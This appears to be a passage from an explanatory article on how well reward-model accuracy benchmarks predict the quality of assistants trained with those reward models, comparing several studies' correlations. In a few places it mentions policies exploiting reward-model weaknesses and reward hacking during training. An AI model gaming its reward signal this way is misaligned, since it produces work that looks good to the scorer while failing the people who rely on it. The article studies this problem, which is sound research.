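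Researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating each run three times. The gain in quality usually correlated better with harm-aware accuracy than with ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually produced a better assistant. However, the correlations were below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Harm-aware accuracy has a weakness when the test responses are much worse than the policy's. If the reward model correctly scores all of them below the policy's average, it gets 100% however it ranks them. That could easily happen with a current assistant and the garbled responses in the HH dataset.

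### Measuring the correlation

Several groups have trained assistants with a range of reward models, or used the models to select responses, and checked whether accuracy predicts the outcome:

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Picking the best of 16 responses | Seven automated tests | 0.87 |
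| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Choosing pairs for training | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight automated tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Scores from another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Accuracy predicted the outcome best where only the reward model's rankings mattered. In best-of-N selection, where a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses, the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose.

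Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which depends on rankings in a similar way. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it ranked highest for each prompt with one it ranked lower, then trained Llama to favour the higher-ranked response. The reward model never scored responses from the partly trained assistant, so the assistant had less opportunity to exploit it. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to PPO, where over-optimisation may be a larger problem.

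The study compared twelve measures, seven based on human votes and five on questions with checkable answers. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the finished assistants. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value. One of the seven human-vote measures was a Brier score, but it also measured the ranking of chatbots, so the study doesn't show whether the probabilities assigned to individual responses predict how much people like the assistant.

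A reward model's accuracy on its weakest prompt categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

### Why the correlations differ so much

With only seven or nine reward models, a correlation can depend heavily on one or two of them. In Frick and colleagues' study, the two Athene reward models had the highest accuracy and produced the two most popular assistants. Recalculating from the published accuracies on all prompts gives a correlation of 0.71 for the nine models, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation falls to 0.28.

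The opposite happened in Lai and colleagues' study, where RRM-32B had ordinary accuracy but led to a very poor result. Recalculating from the published scores for the other six reward models raises the correlations for accuracy from 0.22–0.38 to 0.65–0.81. The researchers recommend a stricter measure, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons are also right, and report correlations of 0.92–0.96 for it. Without RRM-32B, these fall to 0.81–0.92, which is still higher than for accuracy, but six models are too few to show a clear difference. Checking the reasons may be useful mainly because it can identify a reward model like RRM-32B before training begins.

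A correlation is also weaker when the reward models differ little in accuracy, because other factors that affect training can easily outweigh small differences. Lai and colleagues' reward models all scored between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, while the 113 in *RewardBench 2* ranged from poor to excellent.

The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* suggest that more accurate reward models produce a better policy mostly up to a point. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 across nine tests before PPO. The weakest reward models produced poorer results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark mostly brought the policy to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a similar model trained with DPO.

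The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Some had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with Tulu 3 but went through different later training. Others were trained on different prompts. Both mismatches led to significantly worse assistants, and the difference in starting model had the larger effect. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores were therefore poor choices for this policy. The researchers advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the model.

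The test also has to cover what the assistant will do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a Tulu 3 policy with 17 reward models on prompts in several languages. Accuracy on its own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results (a correlation of at least 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Shang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

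*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Such comparisons tend to favour the new benchmark, because its developers also choose the tasks that measure success. The comparisons are good evidence that a test should resemble the intended use, but weaker evidence that one benchmark is better than another in general.

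Finally, the studies measure a better assistant in different ways. Frick and colleagues used votes from people who may share tastes with those who labelled the test pairs. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlations with accuracy on human preferences fell slightly. Lai and colleagues' average includes advanced maths and coding, where an assistant can get worse while becoming more pleasant to talk to. Razin, Shang and their colleagues used ArmoRM to represent true quality, but it matched only 60.6% of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' data. Their experiments help explain how reward errors affect training, but they can't establish how strongly agreement with people predicts whether people will like an assistant.

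### The value of agreement itself

Yang and colleagues accept that agreement may not correlate perfectly with training results, but suppose it is still somewhat desirable "in and of itself". One good reason to think so is that the result of a training run also depends on the policy, the algorithm, the drift penalty and when training stops. Another is that a developer may use the same preference model to filter training data or select responses, and a good result from one run is weak evidence of how well the model will do those jobs.

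Accuracy also gives some protection against reward hacking. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the original policy. When a preference model ranks responses less accurately than chance and still produces a reasonable assistant, as RLAIF-30B's did, the developer doesn't know what made the training work, and a longer run or a different policy could give a much worse result.

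The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the labels. The few-shot version of RLAIF-30B gained 11 points of agreement on harmlessness but lost the ability to answer ordinary questions. A developer who had also tested it on the helpfulness pairs might have noticed the problem before training.

Another reason to measure agreement is that scoring a few thousand labelled pairs takes few resources, whereas Frick and colleagues had enough to train and test assistants for only nine reward models. A developer can use agreement to rule out the weakest reward models, then train a small assistant with each of the rest and have people read the responses at several points during training.
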